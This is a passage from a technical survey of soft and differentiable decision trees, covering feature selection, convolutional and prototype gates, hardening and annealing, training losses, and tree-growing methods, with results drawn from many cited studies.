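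*End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* takes the second approach. Its training objective adds the same penalty λ₀ for each feature in use and a term that discourages large weights. After each gradient step, the algorithm sets a feature's weights to zero in every gate if the square root of the sum of their squares across all gates is below √(2ηλ₀), where η is the step size. The penalty λ₀ starts at zero and rises during training, so the model can learn from all the features before dropping any.

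In a test with simulated data, only 8 of 512 correlated features affected the outcome. With 1,000 training examples, the method selected exactly those 8. With 100 examples, it selected 12 on average, so some of the features a reader would find at the gates did not affect the outcome.

The effect on accuracy was usually small or positive. The researchers compared skinny and dense ensembles of soft trees on ten real datasets using the AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The skinny trees matched or beat the dense ones on nine datasets. On one of these, Madelon, using 1 in 26 features raised the AUC from 65.3% to 95.4%, presumably because many of the rest were noise. On the tenth dataset, Smk, using 1 in 253 features lowered the AUC from 84.1% to 79.3%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the compression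 comes "without any loss in performance".

A separate comparison used single trees limited to half of the features. On four datasets, the skinny tree had an AUC between 88.7% and 99.2%, while a hard oblique tree with a penalty at each node stayed below 59%. The two models also differ in their routing and training, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Soft trees with a group lasso, a different penalty on whole features, are a closer comparison, and their AUC was between 76.2% and 93.8%.

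### Filters that slide over an image

For images, a gate can look for a local pattern wherever it appears. The convolutional gates of Bertsimas and colleagues do this with a filter, which is a small grid of weights. The gate slides the filter over the image, computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position, and replaces negative results with zero. It then keeps the largest value in each block of two by two positions, which gives a smaller map P, and computes

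f(x) = a·P + b

where a holds one weight for each position in the map. A reader can look at the filter, at the map it produces for a particular image, and at the weights in a, which show the parts of the image that matter most to the gate.

The best trees of each kind reached the following accuracies:

| Images | Dense gates | Convolutional gates |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.61% | 98.87% |
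| Clothing | 90.55% | 92.21% |
| Faces, male or female | 95.67% | 97.00% |
| Small colour photographs, ten classes | 53.29% | 68.64% |

The more complex gate improved accuracy substantially only on the photographs, so a dense gate, which is easier to display, is nearly as accurate on the other images.

The linear functions at the leaves of these trees also lengthen an explanation. For 784 pixels and ten classes, one such leaf at depth 8 holds 7,850 numbers and the eight dense gates on the path to it hold 6,280 in total, so the leaf makes up more than half of the explanation.

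Drawing a gate's weights as an image reveals more for some gates than for others. When Bertsimas and colleagues drew the dense gates of a digit tree, the weights near the root covered a ring-like area and did "not form specific shapes". Deeper gates had more structure. For faces, they trained a convolutional tree with 31 gates and displayed six, chosen after inspection because their weights had meaningful shapes. One emphasises the eyes and the area between them, and it favours the right branch for 83% of female faces and 30% of male ones. These examples show that some gates can be read, but they don't establish whether the other 25 can.

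Bertsimas and colleagues also generated images that produce the strongest response at each gate. In a tree trained on the photographs, one gate separated blue backgrounds from blue objects. This is a sensible shortcut for telling animals from vehicles in this dataset, because many of the cats and dogs appear against blue backgrounds and the blue objects tend to be cars or trucks. A reader who knows about the shortcut can anticipate mistakes, for example with a red car in front of a blue wall. The researchers conclude that these trees struggle to learn more abstract properties such as shape, which probably explains why they are much less accurate than deep networks on such photographs.

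### Neural networks inside the gates

Kontschieder and colleagues use a deep convolutional network to compute f for every gate. Each gate applies the sigmoid to one of the network's outputs. If f is linear in the raw input instead, the model is again an oblique soft tree.

The network accounts for most of the accuracy. On handwritten digits, 80 trees with linear gates had an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for a standard convolutional network. Replacing that network's final softmax layer with ten trees of depth 5 lowered its error rate to 0.7%. In a larger experiment with 1,000 classes of image, adding 30 trees of depth 15 to a network lowered its top-five error rate (the share of images whose correct label was not among its top five guesses) from 10.02% to 7.84%.

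If those 30 trees are full, they have about 983,000 gates in total. Each gate weighs 500 randomly chosen outputs from a layer of the network, and none of those outputs has a name. By the end of training, most gate values were close to 0 or 1, so an image followed fairly definite routes through the trees. A reader could therefore see which way the image went at each node, but not why it went that way.

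Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests*, object that this design gives up a main attraction of decision trees, that each input visits only a few nodes. A different readout could meet this objection, which concerns the routing, but it would not fix the problem with the gates. Li and colleagues write that when small networks are used as routers, "each decision is made by a small black box", and the same applies to the trees in *Adaptive Neural Trees*. Ji and colleagues add that, without explicit constraints, a network's intermediate values may encode spurious correlations. Arranging the network as a tree does not prevent this.

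### Image patches as tests

ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues' bird-recognition model, also puts a convolutional network before the tree, but a reader can look at the prototype at each gate.

The network turns a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, with 256 numbers for each. A gate measures the distance from its prototype p, another list of 256 numbers, to every patch in the grid and uses the closest one, z*:

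p_right(x) = exp(−‖z* − p‖)

A perfect match has distance 0 and sends all the probability to the right branch. The two branches are equally likely at a distance of about 0.69, and at a distance of 3 the right branch gets only 5%.

Training adjusts the prototypes freely, so they need not correspond to any picture. After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest patch from the training images and display that patch at the node, so the reader sees the patch that the gate uses. The average distance between a prototype and its replacement was only 0.002, and accuracy hardly changed.

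A reader can follow a path through ProtoTree as a series of questions about the bird. One example path identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, black wing and lack of a black stripe near the eye. ProtoPNet, an earlier network, makes each prediction by adding up weighted similarities to all 2,000 of its prototypes, about ten times as many as ProtoTree has.

ProtoTree was also more accurate than ProtoPNet, at 82.2% against 79.2%, but the two used different convolutional networks, so the tree may not account for the whole difference. Networks without a readable structure reached between 85.8% and 87.5% on images of the same size. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2%, which is within that range. The five trees have 1,008 prototypes in total, and explaining one prediction can involve up to 45 of them if each tree uses a single path.

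Displaying the prototypes also revealed biases the tree had learned. One gate used a green leaf to distinguish a grey catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training images were usually surrounded by sky or water. The path for a white-breasted nuthatch included a patch of sky. Nauta and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage, because people can discover a bias that would otherwise stay hidden. They also report that prototypes near the root are sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, possibly because a single patch there has to split a very mixed set of birds. Every path starts at the root, so an unclear prototype there makes every path harder to read.

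### Does a match mean what it appears to mean?

A gate in a ProtoTree only compares two lists of 256 numbers. When it matches a patch of a new picture to a red chest, a reader will assume that it has detected a red chest, but Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear why the model rates two patches as similar.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations are readable only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested this assumption and found failures in both directions.

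One experiment added noise to correctly classified bird pictures so that a prototype would match the wrong part of the bird. The noise was too faint for people to see, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before the noise was added. The network still predicted the right species, so the error in the explanation could not be detected from its accuracy.

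In the other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. They then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test images. In the examples they display, the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the uncompressed version, although the two versions looked almost the same to people. The network had apparently learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation still showed part of a bird.

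These experiments did not test ProtoTree. Both models compare patches by their distance inside a convolutional network, so the same failures are possible in ProtoTree, but the experiments don't show how common they would be. Their consequences could also differ. A small change in one similarity shifts ProtoPNet's weighted sum slightly. In a tree that follows the greedy path, a change in distance from 0.6 to 0.8 moves a gate from 0.55 to 0.45, which turns "present" into "absent" and sends the image to another part of the tree.

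Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but do not dispute that they are generally useful. They found that training with perturbed or compressed images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy. They expect people to notice a misplaced bird's head easily, and worry more about medical images, where a wrong match may look reasonable. Nauta and colleagues suggest labelling each prototype to show whether colour or shape matters most, or displaying a cluster of similar patches instead of one. Either would narrow down what a match means, though a label for colour and shape would not reveal a dependence on compression.

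The location of a match is also approximate. ProtoTree enlarges its 7 by 7 grid to the size of the picture and draws a rectangle around the best match. Each grid cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, but after many layers of convolution its values can also depend on pixels outside that area. Ji and colleagues note that many self-explaining image models have this problem because they assign importance to internal feature maps and only approximate the importance of individual pixels.

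### Pixel weights or prototypes?

The case for pixel weights is that they act directly on the input. A reader can calculate a dense gate's exact output from the image and the gate's weights by multiplying and adding. Bertsimas and colleagues make the same argument for their convolutional gates, which contain a single convolutional layer and do not depend on the results of other gates. Visualizing what such a gate responds to is therefore more direct than doing so for a unit deep inside a network.

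A linear gate can be hard to understand even when all its weights are displayed. A picture of the weights does not show how much each pixel contributes, since a large weight on a pixel that is always zero has no effect. If two neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same value, weights of 5 and −5 on them almost cancel out, yet they look like the most important part of the picture. Penalties that favour smooth patterns can help, and Nauta and colleagues credit Hehn and colleagues with using one to make filters clearer. But Nauta and colleagues also argue that linear gates are too weak for good image classification, and their own full-colour patches are easier to recognise than the filters.

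Recognisable patches make an explanation more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Nauta and colleagues call their tree "fully simulatable", which is true only if the reader accepts each similarity score as given. Reproducing a score from the pixels takes more than 20 million network weights, compared with 785 numbers for a dense gate on a 784-pixel image. The prototypes are probably more useful to a user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background, because a patch of sky is easy to recognise. An auditor who has to verify a particular decision can check it by hand using the pixel weights, even if nobody can describe what the test looks for.

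## Can soft routing be made hard without changing the model's behaviour?

A tree that predicts from one path has much shorter explanations than a tree that averages over its leaves. Hardening a trained soft tree replaces each gate with a yes-or-no test, so every input follows only its greedy path.

Hardening can change predictions because it discards probability that the soft tree uses. In the depth-2 example, it keeps only leaf 4 and discards 0.67 of the probability, which is too much for the truncation bound to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

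### How much do trees lose?

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured the loss in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Each soft tree was a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the highest possible reward is 500. After training, they converted the soft trees into hard trees that test one feature at a time. They compared these with neural networks and with hard trees trained directly with their own method, SYMPOL. The table gives average rewards over 25 test episodes.

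| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion | Hard tree trained directly | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |

The converted trees did worse on every task. With a different training algorithm, the CartPole reward fell even further, from 500 to 11. On five tasks in which an agent crosses a small grid, the reward fell by 2% to 69%.

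Hard trees can still express good policies for most of these tasks. The directly trained trees match the soft trees on CartPole and nearly match them on Pendulum, so the large losses on those two tasks come from the conversion. On LunarLander, even the directly trained tree performs far worse than the network. When Marton and colleagues write that SYMPOL has no information loss, they mean that the tree they train is the tree they use. This doesn't guarantee that the tree performs as well as a network.

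The conversion also reduced each weighted sum to a single feature as well as making the routing hard, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost reward was due to hard routing. In a small CartPole soft tree that Marton and colleagues display, for example, the root gives a weight of −1.14 to the cart's position, −0.30 to its velocity, 0.94 to the pole's angle and 0.11 to the pole's angular velocity. Keeping only the weight that is largest in magnitude would leave a test of the cart's position, which they describe as unnecessary for solving the task.

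Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, compare soft and hard routing while keeping the gates' inputs the same. They hardened adaptive neural trees, whose gates contain small networks, on eight classification datasets. Average accuracy stayed the same on two datasets, but fell from 91.09% to 87.92% on a dataset of letters and from 84.20% to 76.36% on one of sensor readings.

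The damage was more uneven than the averages show. On satellite images, accuracy averaged over ten runs fell from 88.15% to 83.73%, while the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.58 to 13.53 percentage points. Those figures would be consistent with nine trees losing nothing and one losing about 44 points. Each hardened tree should therefore be tested individually, even if the method usually works.

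### Lowering the temperature during training

Hardening changes a tree's behaviour little if its gates are already close to 0 or 1. Training at a low temperature produces such gates, but it makes gradient descent difficult. At a temperature of 1, a sigmoid gate has a slope of about 0.25 both at its boundary and 0.1 away from it. At a temperature of 0.01, the slope is 25 at the boundary but only 0.0045 at a distance of 0.1. Most inputs then provide almost no gradient, and the few near the boundary provide a very large one.

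Temperature annealing avoids this by starting with soft gates and cooling them gradually. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* uses the schedule

T(s) = T₀ · (T_min / T₀)^(s/S)

where T₀ is the starting temperature, T_min the final one, s the current stage and S the number of stages. After training, the researchers "freeze" the tree by replacing each gate with a yes-or-no test and each leaf distribution with its most likely class. Unlike the CartPole conversion, freezing keeps all the weights.

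They tried several schedules on 10,000 simulated points with two features and four classes. All the trees had 63 gates.

| Temperature during training | Soft tree's accuracy | Accuracy after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| From 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| From 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

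The best schedule lost 0.05 percentage points, a net difference of one example in a test set of 2,000. It also produced a better soft tree than any fixed temperature. Starting at 100 worked less well, perhaps because half of that schedule's stages are above a temperature of 1, where the gates barely separate these inputs.

On the same data, an ordinary univariate tree reached 57.10%, a hard oblique tree 59.75% and a neural network 97.80%. These two conventional trees had at most 15 tests each, while the frozen tree, which is also hard and oblique, reached 91.80% with 63. Since hard routing lowered the frozen tree's score very little, the conventional trees' poor results must come mainly from their size and training. The study instead presents those results as a consequence of making a model interpretable. A tree with 63 oblique tests is still difficult to read.

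### Gates that reach 0 and 1

A sigmoid gate never quite reaches 0 or 1, so every leaf keeps some probability at any temperature above zero. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* describes a family of gates that do reach both values. Such a gate gives exactly 0 below −θ and exactly 1 above θ, and a polynomial joins the two. The family includes the smooth-step function, which the paper credits to Hazimeh and colleagues (2020). A suitable cubic for the middle part is

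S(z) = 1/2 + 3z/(4θ) − z³/(4θ³), for −θ ≤ z ≤ θ

where z is the gate's weighted sum plus its constant. With θ = 1, the gate gives 0.5 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 0.5, and 1 from z = 1 upwards.

If a gate assigns one branch a probability of exactly 0, removing all the leaves below that branch does not change the average. When this happens at every gate on an input's path, one leaf has all the probability, and hardening cannot change that prediction. Inputs inside a transition zone still reach several leaves.

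But the slope of the flat parts is exactly zero, so an input outside the transition zone cannot correct the gate. Frosst and Hinton had a milder version of this problem with sigmoid gates, where some nodes sent almost everything to one subtree and their gradients stayed close to zero. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty that encourages each node to use both subtrees equally, averaged over the training data.

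That penalty balances the tree but does not make its routing harder. Suppose one gate splits every input 0.5 to 0.5, and another sends half of the inputs entirely left and half entirely right. Both average 0.5, so they receive the same penalty. A penalty on the entropy of the routing distinguishes them, because the entropy is 0.693 for every input at the first gate and 0 at the second. The penalty on spread-out routing that Bertsimas and colleagues used has a similar purpose. But an entropy penalty alone would be just as low for a gate that sends every input left, so it makes sense to combine it with a balance penalty.

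### Two training losses

The training loss also affects how well a tree survives hardening. Let T(k) be the target probability of class k. One option is to compute the cross-entropy of each leaf separately and average the results:

L_leaf(x) = −Σ P(ℓ | x) Σ T(k) ln Q(k | ℓ)

The outer sum is over leaves and the inner one over classes. The other option is to average the leaf distributions first and compute the cross-entropy of the result:

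L_avg(x) = −Σ T(k) ln [Σ P(ℓ | x) Q(k | ℓ)]

Here the outer sum is over classes and the inner one over leaves. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives, for each class,

ln [Σ P(ℓ | x) Q(k | ℓ)] ≥ Σ P(ℓ | x) ln Q(k | ℓ)

Multiplying by −T(k) reverses the inequality, and summing over the classes gives L_avg ≤ L_leaf. The two losses are equal if, for each class with a positive target, all the leaves that the input reaches assign the same probability.

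The difference matters most when the target is uncertain, as it often is in distillation. Suppose the target is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and an input reaches two leaves with equal probability. One leaf gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average matches the target, so L_avg has its lowest possible value, 0.693. L_leaf is 1.204, because each leaf is wrong on its own. The hardened tree would return 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.5.

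With a definite target, both losses fall as the leaves give the right class a higher probability, but by different amounts. If the true class is B in the depth-2 example, L_avg is 0.662 and L_leaf is 1.061. Most of L_leaf comes from leaf 1, which gives B a probability of only 0.1. A small increase in that probability reduces L_leaf about five times as much as it reduces L_avg. Training on L_leaf therefore corrects such a leaf more strongly than training on L_avg, which allows leaves 3 and 4 to compensate for it.

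Frosst and Hinton use the leaf-by-leaf loss, but their equation 3 contains a mistake. It reads

L(x) = −log [Σ P(ℓ | x) Σ T(k) log Q(k | ℓ)]

The logarithm of a probability is at most 0, so the expression in square brackets is also at most 0 and has no real logarithm. Removing the outer logarithm gives L_leaf, which matches the paper's description of the loss in words.

### Training the hard tree directly

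Another approach is to keep the tree hard throughout training, so that there is nothing to convert at the end. The tree rounds each gate to 0 or 1 when it makes a prediction. Because a hard test has no slope for gradient descent to follow, straight-through gradients compute the corrections as if the rounding had not happened.

SYMPOL uses this method both for the tests and to choose one feature at each node. The resulting trees were fairly small, averaging 50.5 nodes after redundant parts were removed. Training them was delicate because a change near the root can redirect many inputs at once. As training went on, Marton and colleagues therefore collected more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount.

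Panda and colleagues object that straight-through training computes outputs with one function and gradients with another. To demonstrate the problem, they took a tree whose correct weights they knew, reset the weights at the root, and kept everything else fixed. Training with straight-through gradients settled on a poor solution, while a method that blended the two best leaves moved steadily towards the correct weights.

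Their alternative, DTSemNet, is a neural network that selects exactly the same leaf as a hard oblique tree. Let zᵢ be the weighted sum plus the constant at node i. Each leaf's score is the total of |zᵢ| over all nodes, minus |zᵢ| for every node on the leaf's path where the input should turn the other way. Only the leaf at the end of the correct path has nothing subtracted, so it always has the highest score.

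In the depth-2 example, the values are 0.41 at the root, −4.60 on the left and 0.20 on the right, and their absolute values sum to 5.21. The hard tree turns right twice and reaches leaf 4, which scores the full 5.21. Leaf 3 scores 5.01 after subtracting 0.20, leaf 1 scores 4.80 after subtracting 0.41, and leaf 2 scores 0.20 after subtracting both 0.41 and 4.60. These scores change gradually with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train them.

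For classification, each class receives the score of its best leaf. On handwritten digits, with all trees at depth 8, DTSemNet was 96.16% accurate, compared with 94.00% for DGT, a hard oblique tree trained with straight-through gradients, and 94.45% for the soft tree that Frosst and Hinton trained on the true labels. On letters, DTSemNet reached 89.19% and DGT 86.13%, but the soft adaptive neural trees were more accurate, at 91.09%.

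The same study suggests that restricting each test to one feature can reduce performance more than hard routing does. On LunarLander, DTSemNet averaged a reward of 252.5, slightly more than the neural network's 245, while DGT averaged 183.6. A third kind of hard tree, which also used straight-through gradients but tested single features, averaged −85. The single-feature restriction may also explain SYMPOL's weak result on LunarLander, although the two studies trained their models differently.

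Regression needs an extra step because each leaf of these trees holds a linear function. Panda and colleagues first blend the outputs of several high-scoring leaves, typically four, then gradually reduce the number to one. This method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 13 of 15 datasets. On one dataset of medical scans, its error was 1.09, compared with 1.45 for the same architecture with straight-through gradients.

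The procedure is called approximation-free because, for any given number of leaves, gradient descent improves the same function that makes the predictions. But changing from two leaves to one still hardens the routing. After that, the tests receive no gradient, so training can repair the damage only by adjusting the functions at the leaves.

### Soft only near the thresholds

A tree can also stay hard for most inputs and soft for the rest. Smits (2026), in *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones*, starts with an ordinary univariate tree and adds a band of half-width δ around each threshold t. Outside the band, the input follows one branch as usual. Inside it, the tree blends the predictions of both branches, and the left one has the weight

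(t + δ − x) / 2δ

If the balance test in the credit tree had a half-width of 500, an applicant with a balance of 10,104.5 would be 250 below the threshold, so the left branch would have a weight of 0.75 and the right branch 0.25. An applicant with a balance of 9,000 would go only to the left branch.

Smits compares five ways of choosing δ at each node and recommends the distance from the threshold to the nearest training example on the wrong side. Across 71 datasets, with trees of depth 4, using this distance put 16.7% of inputs inside at least one band. A single path is an exact explanation for the other 83.3%. Smits reports that inputs rarely enter two bands on the same path, so two paths are usually enough to explain inputs inside a band.

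Blending barely improved accuracy, from 72.17% for the ordinary trees to 72.20%. Its main benefit is to identify doubtful cases, since accuracy on inputs outside the bands was 73.97%. Smits also tried giving each band its own hard branch, but overall accuracy fell to 71.36% because the left and right branches had fewer examples to learn from.

### A bridge policy with one test

The bridge study combines annealing with pruning to produce a policy for maintaining steel girders. Its inputs are the proportions of girders in each of four conditions, from best (s₁) to worst (s₄). Each year the policy selects doing nothing (at a simulated cost of 0 units), maintenance (10), repair (100), rehabilitation (1,000) or replacement (2,000). The total cost also includes the risk of failure. The simulations start from random conditions based on records of 222 bridges in Oregon.

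The researchers trained a soft tree with 1,023 gates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training. They also applied an L1 penalty to the sum of the gates' absolute weights, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. After freezing the tree, they simplified it in three steps.

First they removed trivial nodes, whose weights are so small that the constant alone decides the result. Next they used linear programming, which can check whether any input satisfies a set of linear conditions, to find and remove nodes that no input can reach. For example, if one test requires x₁ + x₂ to be above 5, a later branch on the same path that requires it to be below 0 is unreachable. Finally, they merged neighbouring leaves that recommended the same action. Only the first step can change the hard tree's decisions, because it ignores small weights.

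Only one test and two leaves remained. The policy is to repair if

5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0

and otherwise to carry out maintenance.

| Policy | Average cost over 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Neural network with 4,745 parameters | 1,541 |
| Soft tree with 1,023 gates | 1,577 |
| Hard tree with one test | 1,594 |

Freezing and pruning together raised the cost by about 1%. The standard error of each tree's average is more than 20 units, so a difference of 17 could be due to chance. In a second set of simulations, the hard tree cost 1,591, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for policies from two conventional methods. But making the L1 penalty ten times stronger raised the soft tree's cost to 3,754.

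The final policy is short enough to check by hand, and a check shows a flaw in the study's summary of it. According to the study, maintenance may be enough when s₁ is larger than s₂. But with s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.3, the left side of the rule is −0.65, so the policy recommends repair. In practice, it recommends maintenance only if roughly 70% of the girders are in the best condition.

A short policy is also easy to amend. When the researchers added a rule requiring rehabilitation if more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition, the average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561. The learned policy had evidently missed a useful action. Few other tasks are likely to allow 1,023 gates to be reduced to one test with so little loss.

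### Why did the bird tree lose so little?

ProtoTree, a bird-recognition model by Nauta and colleagues, lost only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy when they switched it from averaging to the greedy path, even without annealing. The CartPole soft tree, however, lost about three quarters of its reward with hard routing.

The training loss does not explain the difference. ProtoTree minimises the cross-entropy of its averaged output, so its leaves can compensate for one another, but only slightly when that output is confident. If the averaged output gives the right class a probability of 0.95, any leaf with half of the path probability must give that class at least 0.9. ProtoTree's many nearly uniform leaves also make hardening safer.

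The two tasks also differ in what happens after a mistake. ProtoTree classifies each picture separately, and its greedy path agrees with the average for 98.7% of them. In CartPole, the same rate of agreement would mean six or seven different pushes in 500 steps. Each push affects every later position of the pole, and a falling pole leaves little time for correction. Mistakes in a long series of decisions are not always so serious. Under the bridge policy, a poor choice one year can be corrected the next because girders deteriorate slowly.

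The most important difference is probably that ProtoTree's greedy path uses the same prototypes as the soft tree, whereas the CartPole conversion replaced weighted sums with single features. Hardening the CartPole tree with all its weights intact would show how much this mattered. A hard tree that tests weighted sums can do well on CartPole, since Panda and colleagues trained an oblique one of depth 4 that earned the full 500.

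## How does the way a tree grows set its size?

The bridge study trained a tree with 1,023 gates and pruned all but one after hardening. Other methods keep the tree small by starting with a single leaf and adding a gate only where it reduces the error.

### Choosing the depth in advance

Frosst and Hinton pick the size of the tree first and then train all its parameters together. The number of leaves in a full tree must be a power of two, so a task that needs 40 leaves gets either 32, which is too few, or 64, which is too many. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that the best number will often fall between two of these sizes, and the gap between them doubles with each level.

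A fixed tree can also contain subtrees that it almost never uses. If a gate sends 0.999 of the probability to the right early in training, its gradient is close to zero, and the left subtree receives too little probability to learn much. Bertsimas and colleagues found that inputs were concentrated in a small subset of the leaves in many of their trees.

The balance penalty mentioned earlier works against this. For each gate i, Frosst and Hinton calculate the average share of probability that goes right, counting each input by its probability of reaching the gate:

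αᵢ = Σ P(i | x) pᵢ(x) / Σ P(i | x), summed over the inputs x

They then add to the training loss

−λ · 2^(−d) · [0.5 ln αᵢ + 0.5 ln(1 − αᵢ)]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and d is the depth of the gate. Apart from the factors in front, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split and 3.45 for the gate that sends 0.999 to the right.

The factor 2^(−d) weakens the penalty with depth because even splits are less appropriate deeper in the tree. Near the root, a gate receives all ten digits and can reasonably divide them into two groups of five. A gate just above the leaves may receive only 3s and 8s. If 80% of them are 3s, a gate that separates the two digits perfectly has a penalty of 0.92, and sending some 3s down the branch for 8s would lower it. At depth 7, the factor reduces the correct split's extra penalty, relative to an even split, from 0.22 to 0.002. Frosst and Hinton found that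 this decay improved test accuracy.

Deep gates also receive little data. In a batch of 128 images, a gate at depth 7 receives on average the equivalent of one image, which is far too little to estimate αᵢ. Frosst and Hinton therefore average αᵢ across recent batches, over a window that grows exponentially with depth.

Bertsimas and colleagues penalise uneven use of the leaves across the whole tree instead of at each gate. Both penalties make the tree use parts that would otherwise be idle. This can improve accuracy, but it doesn't shorten an explanation, because the number of gates stays the same and a reader can safely ignore fewer of them.

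### Splitting one leaf at a time

The soft tree of İrsoy and colleagues (2012) starts as a single leaf with a constant output. It then grows by repeating three steps:

1. Replace a leaf with a gate and two new leaves.
2. Train the new gate and its leaves by gradient descent, and keep the rest of the tree fixed.
3. Measure the error on separate validation data. If it has fallen, keep the split and try to split both new leaves in the same way. Otherwise, leave the node as a leaf.

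A hard tree chooses the test at a node using only the examples that reach that node. In a soft tree, every training example influences a new gate, weighted by the example's probability of reaching that gate.

Random starting values worked poorly, so İrsoy and colleagues first find the best yes-or-no test on a single feature, as for a hard tree. They initialize the gate from that test and the two leaves with the values from the hard split. Gradient descent can then tilt the split to include other features.

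These soft trees were much smaller than hard ones on most datasets. On one classification task, the soft trees averaged 17 nodes (gates and leaves together) and the hard trees 1,072. Soft trees aren't always smaller, though. On another task they needed 368 nodes, compared with 354 for the hard trees. Comparing node counts also makes soft trees look simpler than they are, because each soft gate weighs every feature while a hard gate tests only one.

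### Nodes that are partly leaf

Training each split with the rest of the tree fixed means that a poor early split stays in place. İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2014), in *Budding trees*, removed this restriction by letting a node be a leaf and a gate at the same time. İrsoy and Alpaydın give the formula in their work on distributed trees. With p as the probability of the right branch, the output of node m is

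yₘ = γₘ · ρₘ + (1 − γₘ) · [pₘ · y_right + (1 − pₘ) · y_left]

where ρₘ is the node's own value as a leaf and γₘ, its "leafness", is a number between 0 and 1. At γₘ = 1 the node is an ordinary leaf, and at γₘ = 0 it is an ordinary gate.

Because γₘ can take any value between 0 and 1, gradient descent can adjust it along with the weights. In İrsoy and Alpaydın's *Continuously Constructive Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the root starts with γ = 1. When an update lowers γ, the node gains two children, which start as leaves and can grow children of their own. A penalty on 1 − γ pushes each node back towards being a leaf, and a node that returns to γ = 1 loses its children. Growth and pruning therefore happen together, whereas conventional methods grow the tree first and prune it afterwards.

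Any budding tree can become an ordinary soft tree with the same output, so a reader of the finished tree doesn't have to deal with nodes that are partly leaves. Suppose a node has γ = 0.25 and a value of 0.6, and its children are leaves with values of 0.9 and 0.1. Mixing the node's value into its children changes the leaves to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825 and 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225, and the node becomes an ordinary gate.

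The 2012 and 2014 papers use the same ten regression datasets, so their results are comparable. The 2014 errors appear to be on a scale 100 times larger, and the table corrects for this. Each cell gives the average number of nodes and the mean squared error.

| Dataset | Hard tree (2012) | Soft tree split leaf by leaf (2012) | Budding tree (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 201 nodes, 0.326 | 3 nodes, 0.312 | 94 nodes, 0.240 |
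| Concrete | 69 nodes, 0.286 | 13 nodes, 0.264 | 38 nodes, 0.156 |
| Add10 | 202 nodes, 0.267 | 15 nodes, 0.094 | 35 nodes, 0.047 |
| Boston | 18 nodes, 0.344 | 11 nodes, 0.271 | 19 nodes, 0.219 |

On all ten datasets, the budding tree had a lower error than the earlier soft tree but more nodes. The earlier tree's leaf-by-leaf method probably stops too early in some cases, because it rejects any split that doesn't help immediately. On the California dataset, it stopped after one gate. Some of the budding trees' extra nodes may be unnecessary, since İrsoy and Alpaydın note that many nodes finish with γ close to 1 and could be removed with almost no effect on the output.

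The same idea works for neural networks. İrsoy and Alpaydın (2018) gave each layer a leafness, γ, and trained networks to separate two intertwined spirals. They defined a layer's size as 1 plus (1 − γ) times the size of its children. With identical settings, the network stayed at size 1 on the easiest version of the task and grew to about 2.2 and 7 on the harder ones.

### Where should the next split go?

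*Adaptive Neural Trees* lets a tree grow by adding a neural-network layer to the branch leading to a leaf, as well as by splitting the leaf. The algorithm works through the leaves level by level and trains a candidate for each option. It adopts the candidate with the lower validation loss if that loss is below the best so far, and otherwise leaves the leaf unchanged. Once growth stops, it trains the whole tree together. Accuracy dropped at the start of this last phase but always ended higher than during growth.

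Most of the resulting trees were lopsided. The final phase also pushed many gates towards 0 or 1, and in one tree it left a leaf with only 0.09% of the visits. The researchers suggest that removing such a branch would hardly affect accuracy. But accuracy is averaged over many inputs, and an explanation that omits the leaf could be completely wrong for the roughly nine in 10,000 that reach it.

Training a candidate at every leaf is slow in a large tree. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate about a second per candidate, or around ten minutes for each new split when a tree has hundreds or thousands of leaves. Their DeepTree algorithm trains only one candidate at a time:

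1. Calculate each leaf's loss by adding up the losses of all the examples, each weighted by its probability of reaching that leaf.
2. Choose the leaf with the largest total, ignoring leaves that receive too little data.
3. Train a new gate with two leaves for that position while the rest of the tree stays fixed, and insert it.
4. After every few insertions, retrain the whole tree.

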